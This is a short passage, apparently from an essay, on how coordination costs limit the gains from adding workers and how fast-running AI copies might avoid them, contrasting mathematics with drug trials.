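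The need to coordinate limits the benefit of adding workers. Suppose each doubling of a workforce increases its output by only 50%, because people duplicate work and have to keep one another informed. A thousand times as many workers would then produce only about 57 times as much. AI could avoid some of this loss by running fewer copies at higher speed. In Greenblatt's forecast, a company could replace 200 workers with one that thinks 200 times faster and doesn't have to coordinate with the others.

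These limits matter more in some fields than in others. In mathematics, where a computer can check a proof quickly, 20 million fast copies could use most of their speed. In medicine, a drug trial has to last as long as the drug takes to work, however quickly the researchers think.
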